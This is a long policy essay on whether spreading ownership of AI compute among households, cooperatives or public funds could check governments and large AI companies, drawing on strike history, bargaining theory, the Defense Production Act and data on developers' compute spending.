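His point about the conflict of interest is harder to answer. Suppose a safety rule would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's annual payment would fall by about $100. The commissioners would have orders to put safety first, but members of Congress would have to explain the smaller cheque to voters. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), which favours public equity, reports a similar worry that people who are paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes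 Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who adds that the government already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them.

Sanders has argued that public ownership of half of each AI company would make the companies easier to regulate, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. The argument has some merit. He complains that AI companies can spend enormous sums to defeat candidates who want to regulate them, and a public director could see that spending and vote against it. But this safeguard works only as long as the public directors want what the public wants, and a ruler who had won over four commissioners would control half the votes in every large American AI company.

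### Access on the companies' terms

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power, which he would create by giving everyone superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities beyond those of humans. He wants neither a public shareholder nor a utility regulator. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but he thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute by auction. He also promises a private mode that even Meta couldn't read, and more open-weight models.

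His lawyer example works less well if the person is suing Meta. Their AI lawyer would run on Meta's machines, and although the private mode might keep the case confidential, Meta could still slow the lawyer down or switch it off. The person could use a competitor's AI, or an open model on somebody else's hardware. That would protect them against one company, but only weakly against a government that can give orders to all the companies with enough compute to run such a lawyer.

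Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, makes the more general objection that a few companies would still own the compute and decide who gets it. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, would impose common-carrier duties on these companies where necessary and make them disclose how much compute they control, who gets it and at what price. She also suggests that anyone building a large data centre might have to set aside "civic compute credits" for non-profit organisations, local governments and schools, much as American cable companies had to provide public-access channels. Public compute may help too, but only if the public body owns the machines. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, observed that the original plan for NAIRR would have amounted to a few contracts with the large cloud companies.

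Zuckerberg says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and send compute to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Daly objects in his blog reply, *The Future is for Everyone*, that auctions send things to whoever can pay. Suppose 100 hours of compute are for sale. A company wants 90 of them and would pay up to $5 an hour, while 50 people want one hour each and would pay up to $2. The price could settle at a low $2, and 40 of the 50 people would still get nothing, though they may have needed the hour as badly as the company did and just had less money.

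Zuckerberg takes the danger of self-improving AI more seriously than his critics allow. He expects AI systems to improve themselves, and thinks one might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. So he wants Meta and other companies to build enough compute to compete on self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. But if his estimate is right, a majority may not be enough. If a self-improving system had 10% of the compute and used it 100 times as efficiently as the rest was used, it would have about 11 times the effective capacity of the other 90%. Dispersed owners could therefore hold most of the chips and still be far behind.

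To keep himself from deciding everything, Mark Zuckerberg is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them. This is more than a promise to behave well. But the power he describes covers releases, not how compute is allocated, and he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so he has much influence over who its directors are.

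### If the courts stop working

All these proposals assume that someone can make a powerful company or official obey. If a cloud company overcharges a start-up, the start-up needs a regulator who will act and a court that will back the regulator. The commission needs a president who respects its independence. Zuckerberg's plan depends more on competition and his own good faith, but it also assumes that the government will leave people free to use the AI he gives them.

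AI itself may weaken these institutions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that human officials have strong reasons to resist abuses by a president, such as fear of prosecution, concern for their reputations or a guilty conscience. A government that replaced them with obedient AI systems would lose that resistance. Advocates of dispersal want a check that still works when the regulator obeys the person it should restrain.

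But title to a chip gives little protection if no court will enforce it, so the 400 members with a server in a cloud firm's building would be no better protected than Sanders's fund. Owners with custody and operational control could act without a judge, but only until someone seized the machine. Ownership can also become concentrated again if the state does nothing. RadicalxChange notes that Russia gave every citizen shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, and that well-placed buyers soon bought them cheaply and became oligarchs. It concludes that a collective fund should hold the public's stake, though it admits that such a fund would be vulnerable to capture.

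Dispersal also needs working institutions to get started, because someone has to raise the money, buy the chips and distribute them fairly. A country that can do this can probably regulate its cloud companies too, and regulation would help people sooner. The argument for doing both is that institutions often decay slowly. If one commission holds the votes, a ruler may need to win only once. To take the chips of a thousand owners while some judges are still independent, he may have to fight many cases in many courts, and some of those owners will win.

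## Whether owning compute gives the bargaining power of a strike

Holding on to the chips is worthwhile only if switching them off works like going on strike, as Trammell and Ho suggest it could. Strikes won workers a great deal because of certain features of labour and workplaces, and chips lack several of those features.

### Why coal strikes worked

An employer can't stockpile work the way he can stockpile a few weeks' worth of coal. Forcing people to work is also expensive. A soldier can march a miner underground, but someone who knows enough about mining has to stay there to tell whether the miner is really trying. This was hard in the nineteenth century, because a pair of miners usually had a chamber to themselves and decided where to cut and how much to leave standing so that the roof didn't fall in.

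The third reason was the miners' place in the economy. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, points out that industrial countries drew their energy from a few coalfields and moved it along a few railways and canals to factories, ports and power stations. Workers at the junctions could stop the entire supply. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries, and their strikes lasted longer. Stoppages spread along the coal's route to railway workers, dockers and seamen. In 1889 two waves of strikes in Germany shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. Mitchell argues that industrialists and their political allies later accepted universal suffrage and welfare partly because they feared such strikes. It is hard to say how much of the change coal explains, since wars and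 political parties were also changing these countries, and the miners often lost.

The coal miners' power also gave others a reason to weaken it. After the Second World War, American planners put scarce steel and Marshall Plan money into moving Western Europe from coal to Middle Eastern oil, partly to weaken the miners. Oil needs fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines replaced many of the people who had moved coal. Tankers often left port without a final destination, so a company could send them wherever a strike had cut supplies. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk and the oil network to an electrical grid, where the flow can switch to another path.

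Oil workers could still find a weak point. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut K3, a pumping station that supplied petrol to other pumping stations, and posted guards so that no petrol left. They held the station for two weeks, until the company surrounded it with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food.

### What a ruler can do with other people's machines

Compute is more like oil than labour in most ways, but it resembles labour in one way that helps its owners. Nobody can store an hour of a chip's time, so any hours a machine spends switched off are lost.

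A ruler can seize compute and run it without its owner. Troops who occupy a coal mine still need miners to dig the coal, but troops who occupy a data centre need only a small technical staff to keep it running. Those technicians may have leverage if they refuse to work, but that would be an ordinary strike, which they could hold whether or not they owned any chips.

The ruler can also rent compute from somebody else, much as the oil companies rerouted their tankers. Suppose a government uses 10% of a country's compute and dispersed owners supply half of that. If they all stop, the government loses 5% of the national total, which it can replace by taking about one-eighteenth of the compute everyone else uses. This would anger some people, particularly during a shortage, but the government's work would continue. The owners would have more bargaining power if they held something the government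 couldn't replace, such as a machine next to a sensor network or one with data that exists nowhere else, but ownership schemes generally offer people standard chips.

Finally, a ruler can cut off the electricity or the network. This doesn't break a strike, since a ruler who wants the compute would only be helping the strikers withhold it. But it deprives owners of income until they give in, and it makes it harder for people to use their own machines to organise or expose wrongdoing.

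Compute owners have some advantages that the miners lacked. They can stop thousands of machines within seconds from anywhere, and they don't have to occupy a site, such as a pumping station, where they could be starved out. An owner with a job and some savings could leave a chip off for months. But many of these plans are meant for a future in which few people have paid work. In that future, compute strikers would lose the income they live on, as workers do in an ordinary strike.

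### When owners of capital go on strike

Business owners are a closer precedent than workers for people who own compute. In "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business owners can punish a government without meaning to. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, explains the argument with the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Firms hire fewer people, some investors move their money abroad, and voters blame the government for the slump, all without anyone having to organise it. In a market system, a government can't order people to invest, so it has to give them a reason to, and every politician knows this. Lindblom thought this repressed change without stopping it completely.

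If a million dispersed owners of compute all feared that the government would confiscate their chips, many would stop buying new ones without having to coordinate. They would find this attractive because it is hard to get so many people to act together.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, formally modeled the broader claim that every government under capitalism must protect the owners' essential interests. They found it false once policies have settled, because with the right taxes and transfers a government can redistribute almost any amount of consumption from owners to workers while private investment continues. They found some truth in the claim when owners expect a policy that hasn't yet started.

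A simple tax shows how both results can hold. Suppose a chip costs $100 and brings in $120 a year later, after which it is worthless. The government taxes revenue at 50% and lets owners deduct what they invest, with a refund if necessary, so it bears $50 of the cost and takes $60 of the revenue. The owner puts in $50 and gets $60, the same 20% return as before, and so still buys the chip. Now suppose the government announces the tax this year but starts it next year. Anyone who buys a chip this year pays the full $100, gets no deduction, and keeps only $60, so investment stops until the tax begins.

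So the owners' leverage may be greatest while a government is still deciding what to do. A ruler who acts without warning can avoid much of that leverage. Lindblom's argument also assumes that the government leaves the assets with their owners and tries to persuade them to invest. People fear that a future ruler will abandon this restraint.

Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, studied how the Obama administration made policy and concluded that political scientists overemphasise donations and lobbying. They found that companies sometimes deliberately held back investment while demanding reforms, which they call a capital strike. At other times, the threat of disinvestment or talk of falling business confidence was enough. This is good evidence that large banks and corporations can influence a government that wants growth and has to face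 elections, but it comes from one administration and is harder to apply to a dictator. In *The Secret to Corporate Power*, published in YES! Magazine, the same researchers also cite Chile in the early 1970s and, more recently, Venezuela and Greece. They say that reforming governments of this kind faced economic disruption and often military coups as well. Where there was a coup, one can't credit the result to the owners' withdrawal of investment alone.

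In all these cases the powerful owners were already large. If the precedent applies to compute, it applies first to the five hyperscalers, which could alarm a government by delaying a few data centres. A household that chose not to replace its chip would have no such effect unless very many others did the same.

### Owning something that others need

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explains more exactly when ownership gives people bargaining power. It treats owning a machine as the power to exclude others from using it, regardless of who gets the profits.

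"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" gives the example of a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, though, the chef and the tycoon need the skipper's agreement, and the three would split the 240 equally. The chef's share would be 80, less than the training costs, so the chef doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can leave the skipper out and take 120 each, so the chef does learn. The skipper's work is the same in both cases, so the skipper could claim a share of 80 only by owning the yacht.

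The skipper has no competition from other yachts nearby. If the other two could hire a similar yacht for 30, the skipper could hardly demand more than that. An owner of ordinary AI chips does face such competition. If the owner withholds a chip, a customer faces at most the extra trouble and expense of renting a similar one.

Hart and Moore also consider a yacht split into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. If the chef owned one and the skipper the other, the tycoon would need both to agree and would get a third of the 240 instead of half. They conclude that one person should own both parts, and that no more than one person should have a veto over any asset, because every extra veto makes others less willing to invest.

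People who want to check a ruler or a giant company want that veto, and could try to get it by arranging compute so that an important project needed every owner's machine, as the yacht needs its galley. But the tycoon would be 40 better off dealing with one owner instead of two, and could spend part of that gain on buying one of them out. A company that expected to face fifty vetoes would build its own data centre or pay to combine the pieces, and it would spend more to avoid the vetoes the more effective they were.

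*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025) applies this theory to AI. An entrepreneur has knowledge that requires a machine to use. No company can own that knowledge while it is in the entrepreneur's head, but AI may let a company write it down and own it. Suppose that the entrepreneur and the company can make 100 together, that whoever has both the knowledge and the machine can make 40 alone, and that each gets what it could make alone plus half of the rest. An entrepreneur who has both gets 70. If the company owns the machine, neither can make anything alone, so they get 50 each. If the company owns the knowledge too, the entrepreneur gets 30.

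If the entrepreneur owns the machine again but the company keeps the knowledge, each again needs the other, and the entrepreneur's share rises from 30 to 50. This is an argument for spreading ownership of compute, because it could return some of the bargaining power that people lose when AI learns their jobs. But the argument fails as soon as the company can buy another machine. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson themselves expect AI to favour centralisation, and they list weaker labour unions among the ways economic power would turn into political power.

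Hart and Moore assume that everyone respects the agreement about who controls what. Their theory explains what an owner can get from people who obey the law, but it explains little about someone who would simply take the owner's property.

### How a tenth of the compute can count for nothing

Even among law-abiding owners, a share of the compute doesn't bring an equal share of the influence. Suppose a project needs 50 of a country's 100 units of compute. In one country, three owners have 30 units each and ten people have 1 each. In another, three owners have 25 each and twenty-five people have 1 each.

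| Who takes part | Units in the first country | Units in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Two large owners | 60 | 50 |
| One large owner and every small holder | 40 | 50 |
| One large owner and all but one small holder | 39 | 49 |

In the first country, the small holders own 10% of the compute but never affect whether the project can run. Any two large owners can run it without them, and one large owner can't run it even with all of them. Selling the small holders a little more compute might not help, because they gain power only if their compute lets a group run the project when it otherwise couldn't.

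In the second country, the small owners can do this as long as they stay together. Their combined 25 units equal a large owner's. If one of them defects, the others have 24, and a large owner who joins them brings the total to 49, one short of the 50 they need.

Hart and Moore measure bargaining power with the Shapley value, which also applies here. If the owners join the project in a random order, each owner's power is the chance of being the one who brings it up to 50 units. In the first country, each large owner has a one-in-three chance and the small holders have none. In the second, the small holders have a one-in-four chance if they act as one. If they act separately, one of them brings the project up to 50 units only by joining after exactly one large owner and all twenty-four other small holders. The chance of that is 1 in 3,276 for each person, or about 1 in 131 for all twenty-five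 together, so they have less than 1% of the power despite owning a quarter of the compute.

Stopping a project that others want is harder still. The small holders in the second country would have to withhold 51 units and have only 25, so they can't stop anything that two large owners agree on. Small holders would have more power to block a project that needed nearly all the compute. If it needed 95 units, any six of the ten small holders in the first country could block it, although those six together own 6% of the compute. But a government is unlikely to need 95% of a country's chips to run its surveillance.

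### Who can turn the machine off

A shutdown switch could let an owner stop a machine even after someone has taken it. How well it would work depends on the design. In the simplest version, the machine runs until its owner sends a command to stop, so anyone who has the machine can defeat the switch by unplugging the network cable. In a stricter version, the chip needs fresh permission from the owner at set intervals, say every day, so a machine with its cable unplugged stops when its last permission expires.

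Only the stricter version helps much against seizure, but it means that an owner who loses the key or dies could accidentally stop a hospital's computer. Trammell and Ho warn of "immense risks" if someone does this badly with critical infrastructure.

The chip's maker could also issue an update that removes the check for the owner's permission. The check runs in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and a chip typically accepts new firmware only from its maker. The maker could prevent such an update by building the check permanently into the circuits, but then it couldn't repair a flaw in the check. Holding a key may therefore do little to reduce an owner's dependence on Nvidia.

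A court might back a manufacturer that refused to help. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and in one case a magistrate judge in New York turned the government down. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, cites this as a sign that courts may be reluctant to force a company to build something that conflicts with its own product. But that protects only the manufacturer's freedom to refuse, so if the manufacturer were willing to help, the owners of the chips would need some other claim.

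A ruler can also threaten the person who holds the key that lets a machine run. Frightened miners can still dig slowly, but a key works just as well when its owner is frightened. One answer is to split the key. If a machine needs permission from any three of five people living in different countries, a ruler who arrests two of them still can't run it, and a thief or blackmailer with one key can't stop it. But the split key only prevents unauthorized use of the hardware, so the ruler can still take the machine away and buy another.

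The threat to use the switch must also be believable. The earlier cooperative of 400 members could believably threaten to shut its server down for a month, because each member would lose only about $8 of surplus, but the server is so small that the threat would be easy to ignore. A ruler would have good reason to doubt a threat to destroy the chips, because carrying it out after the ruler had ignored it would cost each member $680 and win nothing. The members might do it anyway to protect their reputation for the next dispute. They could also commit themselves in advance by having permission to run the machine lapse automatically unless most members vote to renew it. That would be more convincing, but the machine might stop by accident when too few members voted, such as during the August holidays.

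Getting many owners to act at once is probably the hardest part of a compute strike. If households supply 20% of the compute a government relies on and a quarter of them switch off their machines, the government loses 5% of its compute. Owners also have a reason to break the strike, since compute becomes scarcer and anyone who keeps a machine running can charge more.

As Mitchell recounts, Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike in 1873 because workers organised enough to hold one would already be strong enough to overthrow the state. After the Russian strikes of 1905, Rosa Luxemburg answered that separate disputes could join into one force without a unified political movement. Coal and the railways made this possible, because a stoppage in one place forced stoppages elsewhere. If one household turns off its chip, other households' chips keep working, so Engels's objection is much stronger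 against a compute strike than it was against coal miners' strikes.

### What the government can already order

A government that respects the courts may still be able to make owners give up their compute. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but the act's remaining powers could still break a compute strike.

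Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes two presidential powers. The first lets the president require a company to fill defence orders before anyone else's, which the government does regularly, including for software. The second lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and make companies accept contracts. If either applied to a data centre, the owners would keep their title and get paid, but the government's work would run first. The owners would lose only the right to refuse that work, which they would need in order to strike.

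The second power is less certain. The US government used it to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A cooperative that rents its server to the public would find it hard to refuse on those grounds, since the government would be ordering the same service the public gets. Someone with a chip at home who had never rented it out might have a better case for refusing.

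In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the law's broad wording arguably favoured the government if it only wanted to remove the contract terms barring those uses, but that forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be harder to defend. He added that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a believable threat might be enough. Anthropic didn't give in that week. By Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and had instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government.

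Anthropic owns very little compute, so its dispute with the Pentagon was over a model, but it is still the nearest thing to a test of what happens when one supplier refuses. Anthropic avoided an order, at least then, but it didn't change the Pentagon's mind, and it lost a large customer. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so the government had other suppliers. It would have far more alternatives to a cooperative with eight chips.

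Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years and might limit when a president could use the priority and allocation powers. At least one other part of the Act, which provides financial incentives, seems to have survived, since President Trump used it on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until the law became a general tool for intervening in the economy.

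The Act may also cover the electricity that chips need. In March the administration gave the Department of Energy the power to allocate energy contracts directly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. In principle, a government could use such a power to favour data centres that cooperated with it.

Spreading ownership would make requisitioning compute more work for a government, though not much more if the owners share a hosting firm, since one order to the firm could cover them all. Chips that a million people keep at home are probably safe from this kind of law, because sending a million orders would be impractical. The government would also have little reason to requisition them when it could send five orders to the hyperscalers instead.

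## Whether compute for running models or for training them gives more power

The effect of switching off a chip depends partly on what the chip was doing. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 100,000 chips in 90 days, and the owners of 25,000 refuse to take part. If the other chips work as well as before, training takes 120 days. The company's next model comes out a month late, but users of its current model are unaffected. Now suppose the 100,000 chips are running the current model for customers. If the owners of 25,000 switch them off, the company loses a quarter of its capacity within a minute.

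People who want a check on a ruler should mostly want compute for running models, while a country or company that fears falling behind has more reason to want compute for training them. Whoever controls training compute decides who can make the next model, what it will be good at and which requests it will refuse, and a month's delay in training could let a close rival catch up. But the owners of training chips have leverage only until the training ends. They can refuse a government's order to train a surveillance model, but once somebody else has trained it, the government can copy the weights to any machine that is big enough. The owners of the chips that run the model can refuse at any point while it is in use.

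### Chips that can change jobs

The same chips can usually both train and run models. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the filing for its planned stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A large developer could therefore defend itself against an inference strike by moving chips from training to running models.

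Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. If independent owners withdrew 200,000 H100-equivalents from inference, OpenAI would lose about 23% of its capacity to serve users, but it could replace all of that by moving chips from R&D. Its research would be delayed, while a government agency that relied on its models might notice no change in service.

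Most developers for which there are figures spend more on R&D than on serving users:

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending on R&D | Share on inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
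| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

Epoch AI's figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' stock market filings. Its figures for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 are based on press reports. Another Epoch AI calculation uses 40% as OpenAI's inference share, so "about half" is approximate. The 2026 row for Anthropic is Tom's Hardware's own estimate, which counts the company's internal use of Claude as R&D, even though that use is also inference.

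The final training of a released model takes only a minority of R&D compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which a developer short of training compute could cut to protect its next model. Chips used for research can't also serve customers, though, and Anthropic says that its customers already want more compute than it has.

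A supplier needs a very large block of compute to overwhelm these defences, and SpaceX may have one. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Tom's Hardware reports that either side will be able to cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or less than $1.9 billion a month. SpaceX could soon threaten to withdraw compute that costs more per month than everything Anthropic was using that quarter. Forlini also reports Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

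### What the rest of the world's compute does

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was probably 20% to 30% of the compute then in operation. Epoch's September medians for the three companies add up to about 3.5 million. Adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the compute in operation, depending on how long chips wait to be installed.

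The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the weakest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that Google DeepMind could plausibly have used between a third and two-thirds of Google's compute, and it calls its estimate for Meta "vibe-sy".

Epoch doesn't fully break down the rest. Google and Meta use much of their compute to choose posts and advertisements, and Google also rents a lot to cloud customers. Smaller developers run their own language models, and other companies run open-weight ones. Other chips are used for images, sound, biology and robotics. A government short of compute for inference could take chips from advertising long before it had to do without surveillance.

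The leading developers' share may rise because they have been buying compute faster than everyone else. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an example from Epoch, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because they can't outgrow the world's supply for long. But Anthropic's revenue has been growing even faster than its compute, which gives it the money to rent more. Epoch thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

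Higher rents make it easier for small owners to cover the cost of a machine, but also more tempting to rent the machine to OpenAI, which would then decide what it runs.

### Why inference is easier to spread out

Each person's request to a chatbot is independent of everyone else's, so a machine in Leeds can answer one while a machine in Lagos answers another, without the two communicating. Training a model requires the chips to keep combining their results, which strongly favours putting them in one place.

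Many open-weight models also fit on modest machines. At half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes, which a good home graphics card can hold. The best ones are much bigger. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index in May 2026, has a trillion weights and needs 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s can hold that, with 140 gigabytes to spare.

Large providers still have an advantage, because many customers can share each reading of the weights, which a chip repeats for every token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6. If B people each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the rack needs approximately

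time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

The first expression is the time spent moving data. Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds goes to reading the weights 1,000 times, which takes as long for one person as for hundreds. The second is the time spent on arithmetic. With 10 people, the rack takes 874 milliseconds and produces about 11,000 tokens a second. With 869 people, it takes 1.3 seconds and produces about 667,000. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so adding people makes everyone wait longer without producing more tokens per second.

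The formula overstates the penalty for very small groups because it assumes that the rack reads all the weights each time. Kimi uses only some of them for any one token, so a machine with a single user can skip most of the reading.

Long conversations reduce the number of people a machine can serve at once. The machine has to keep data on each conversation in memory, roughly 0.28 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens and 4 gigabytes for 128,000. The 140 gigabytes left on the eight H100s could hold about 500 of the shorter conversations but only about 33 of the longer ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, notes that long conversations force operators to move some of this data to slower storage. But long conversations also mean that a large provider gains less from having many customers. With 25,000-token prompts, Epoch estimates that serving more people at once stops helping at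 about 130 people instead of 869.

### What a cooperative would pay for its answers

The earlier cooperative of 400 members could run Kimi K2.6 on its eight H100s. Together the chips can read 26.8 terabytes a second, so reading the model's weights once takes at least 19 milliseconds, and about 67 with the inefficiencies that Epoch found in real tests. A small helper model can draft several tokens ahead for Kimi to check, which gives each member using it about three tokens per reading. If 20 members use Kimi at the same time, they get 60 tokens between them every 67 milliseconds, or about 3.2 million an hour.

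Rental rates are one way to price the chips. Epoch's documentation cites August 2025 rates of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a Blackwell chip of the kind in the rack. Adding the 30% rise in 2026 gives about $1.70 and $4.30, so the cooperative's server costs about $13.60 an hour and the provider's rack about $310. Epoch expects the rack to produce about 400,000 tokens a second in practice.

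| Way of getting a million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 | Cost |
|---|---|
| A large provider's rack, always full | $0.21 |
| The cooperative's server, 20 users day and night | $4.20 |
| The cooperative's server, 20 users for six hours a day | $16.80 |
| Buying them from a provider | $12 |

The last row comes from Epoch's calculation that $300 buys 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, apparently including the prompts. At that price, the cooperative saves money if its members keep the server busy for more than about eight and a half hours a day. One person with a server at home would find this hard because they sleep and go to work, while a large provider has customers in every time zone.

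The provider's cost is about a twentieth of the cooperative's even when both machines are always busy. Rents may have risen by more than 30%. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026, about $11.50 per chip-hour, and at that rate the rack would still produce a million tokens for about 57 cents. Real providers also pay for staff and idle machines, but they could cut their prices substantially before losing money, so a cooperative that exists to save money might not survive a price war. A cooperative whose members want a service that nobody else can cut off could accept the extra cost as insurance.

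### When training needs inference

Training now uses a lot of inference because of reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, which is inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely.

Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, and training on that token takes about six. If a developer trains a model on all of its own attempts at a task, inference is a quarter of the arithmetic. If the model makes four attempts for each one it is trained on, inference is 8 of every 14 operations, or 57%. Inference's share of chip time is probably higher, because chips producing text spend much of their time reading weights rather than doing arithmetic.

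If scattered machines can produce these attempts well enough, their owners could delay a rival's next model as well as stop its services. But a developer with a shared pool of chips can produce the attempts itself, so it would probably hire small owners only when they were cheaper or its own chips were all in use.

### Networks of strangers' machines

Some companies want to connect independent owners into one inference service. The brothers David and Daniil Liberman built Gonka, a network in which people contribute chips and a community sets the rules. In *We watched social media concentrate*, Liberman and Liberman (2026) argue that such a network doesn't need to beat the hyperscalers, because its existence "makes the hyperscalers optional" and limits what they can demand. Customers who can leave do get better terms, but a network with 1% of the world's inference capacity can serve only 1%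 of the customers. The Libermans, who have an obvious interest in Gonka's success, also give no figures for its size, speed or prices.

The article also leaves out two practical problems. A customer can't easily tell which model a stranger's machine ran, so a dishonest owner could substitute a smaller one and keep the savings. The network could send a tenth of requests to a second machine and compare the answers, but this would add about 10% to its costs. The owner may also be able to read the customer's prompts unless the machine uses confidential computing.

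The Libermans' best argument is that a network like Gonka has no single point of failure. This protects customers who fear that a company will cut them off, but it also weakens each owner's power to refuse. If one owner refuses to run a government's surveillance model, the network sends the request to the next machine.

### Who will publish the models

Owners of inference compute can only run models that somebody gives them, and the companies with the best models mostly don't release the weights. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. In cyber capabilities, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

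Open models' four-month lag behind closed ones matters little to someone who wants help with a tax form, but it matters more if citizens need their AI to compete with the government's. If the length of task that AI can manage keeps doubling about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute's figures suggest, the best closed models can do tasks about twice as long as the best open ones.

Nobody can take back downloaded weights, so owners would keep what they have if publication stopped. But the gap would then grow by a month every month, reaching 28 months after two years. A company that gives its weights away to win customers may stop once it leads, its government may forbid publication, or it may run out of money. Z.ai, which makes the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025 and took in $27 million.

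Owners could fund model development themselves. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in those six months, a rate that a million households could have covered for $366 each a year. Its spending has probably risen since then. Any household could also download the models without paying.

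## Why frontier training favours a few large owners

Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Split among a million households, that would be $216 each. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, about half of it on R&D, according to Epoch AI, so matching its R&D compute would have cost each household about $8,000. Divided among OpenAI's roughly one billion users, that R&D compute cost about $8 per person. A rival with 10 million users would have to recover about $800 from each to do the same work.

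### Where the advantage comes from

The simplest advantage of size, as the $8 shows, is that a developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model.

Most spending on R&D compute goes on experiments and other work that users never see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of released models. Suppose one idea in ten works and each costs $10 million to test. A company that can afford twenty tests has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, while a company that can afford one test has a 10% chance. Twenty small developers with one test each would together do as well as the larger company, but only if they shared their results.

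Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so a large owner can get more out of its chips by connecting them with very fast links. The connections out of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips carry 28.8 trillion bits a second, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* That is nearly 3,000 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit business internet connection.

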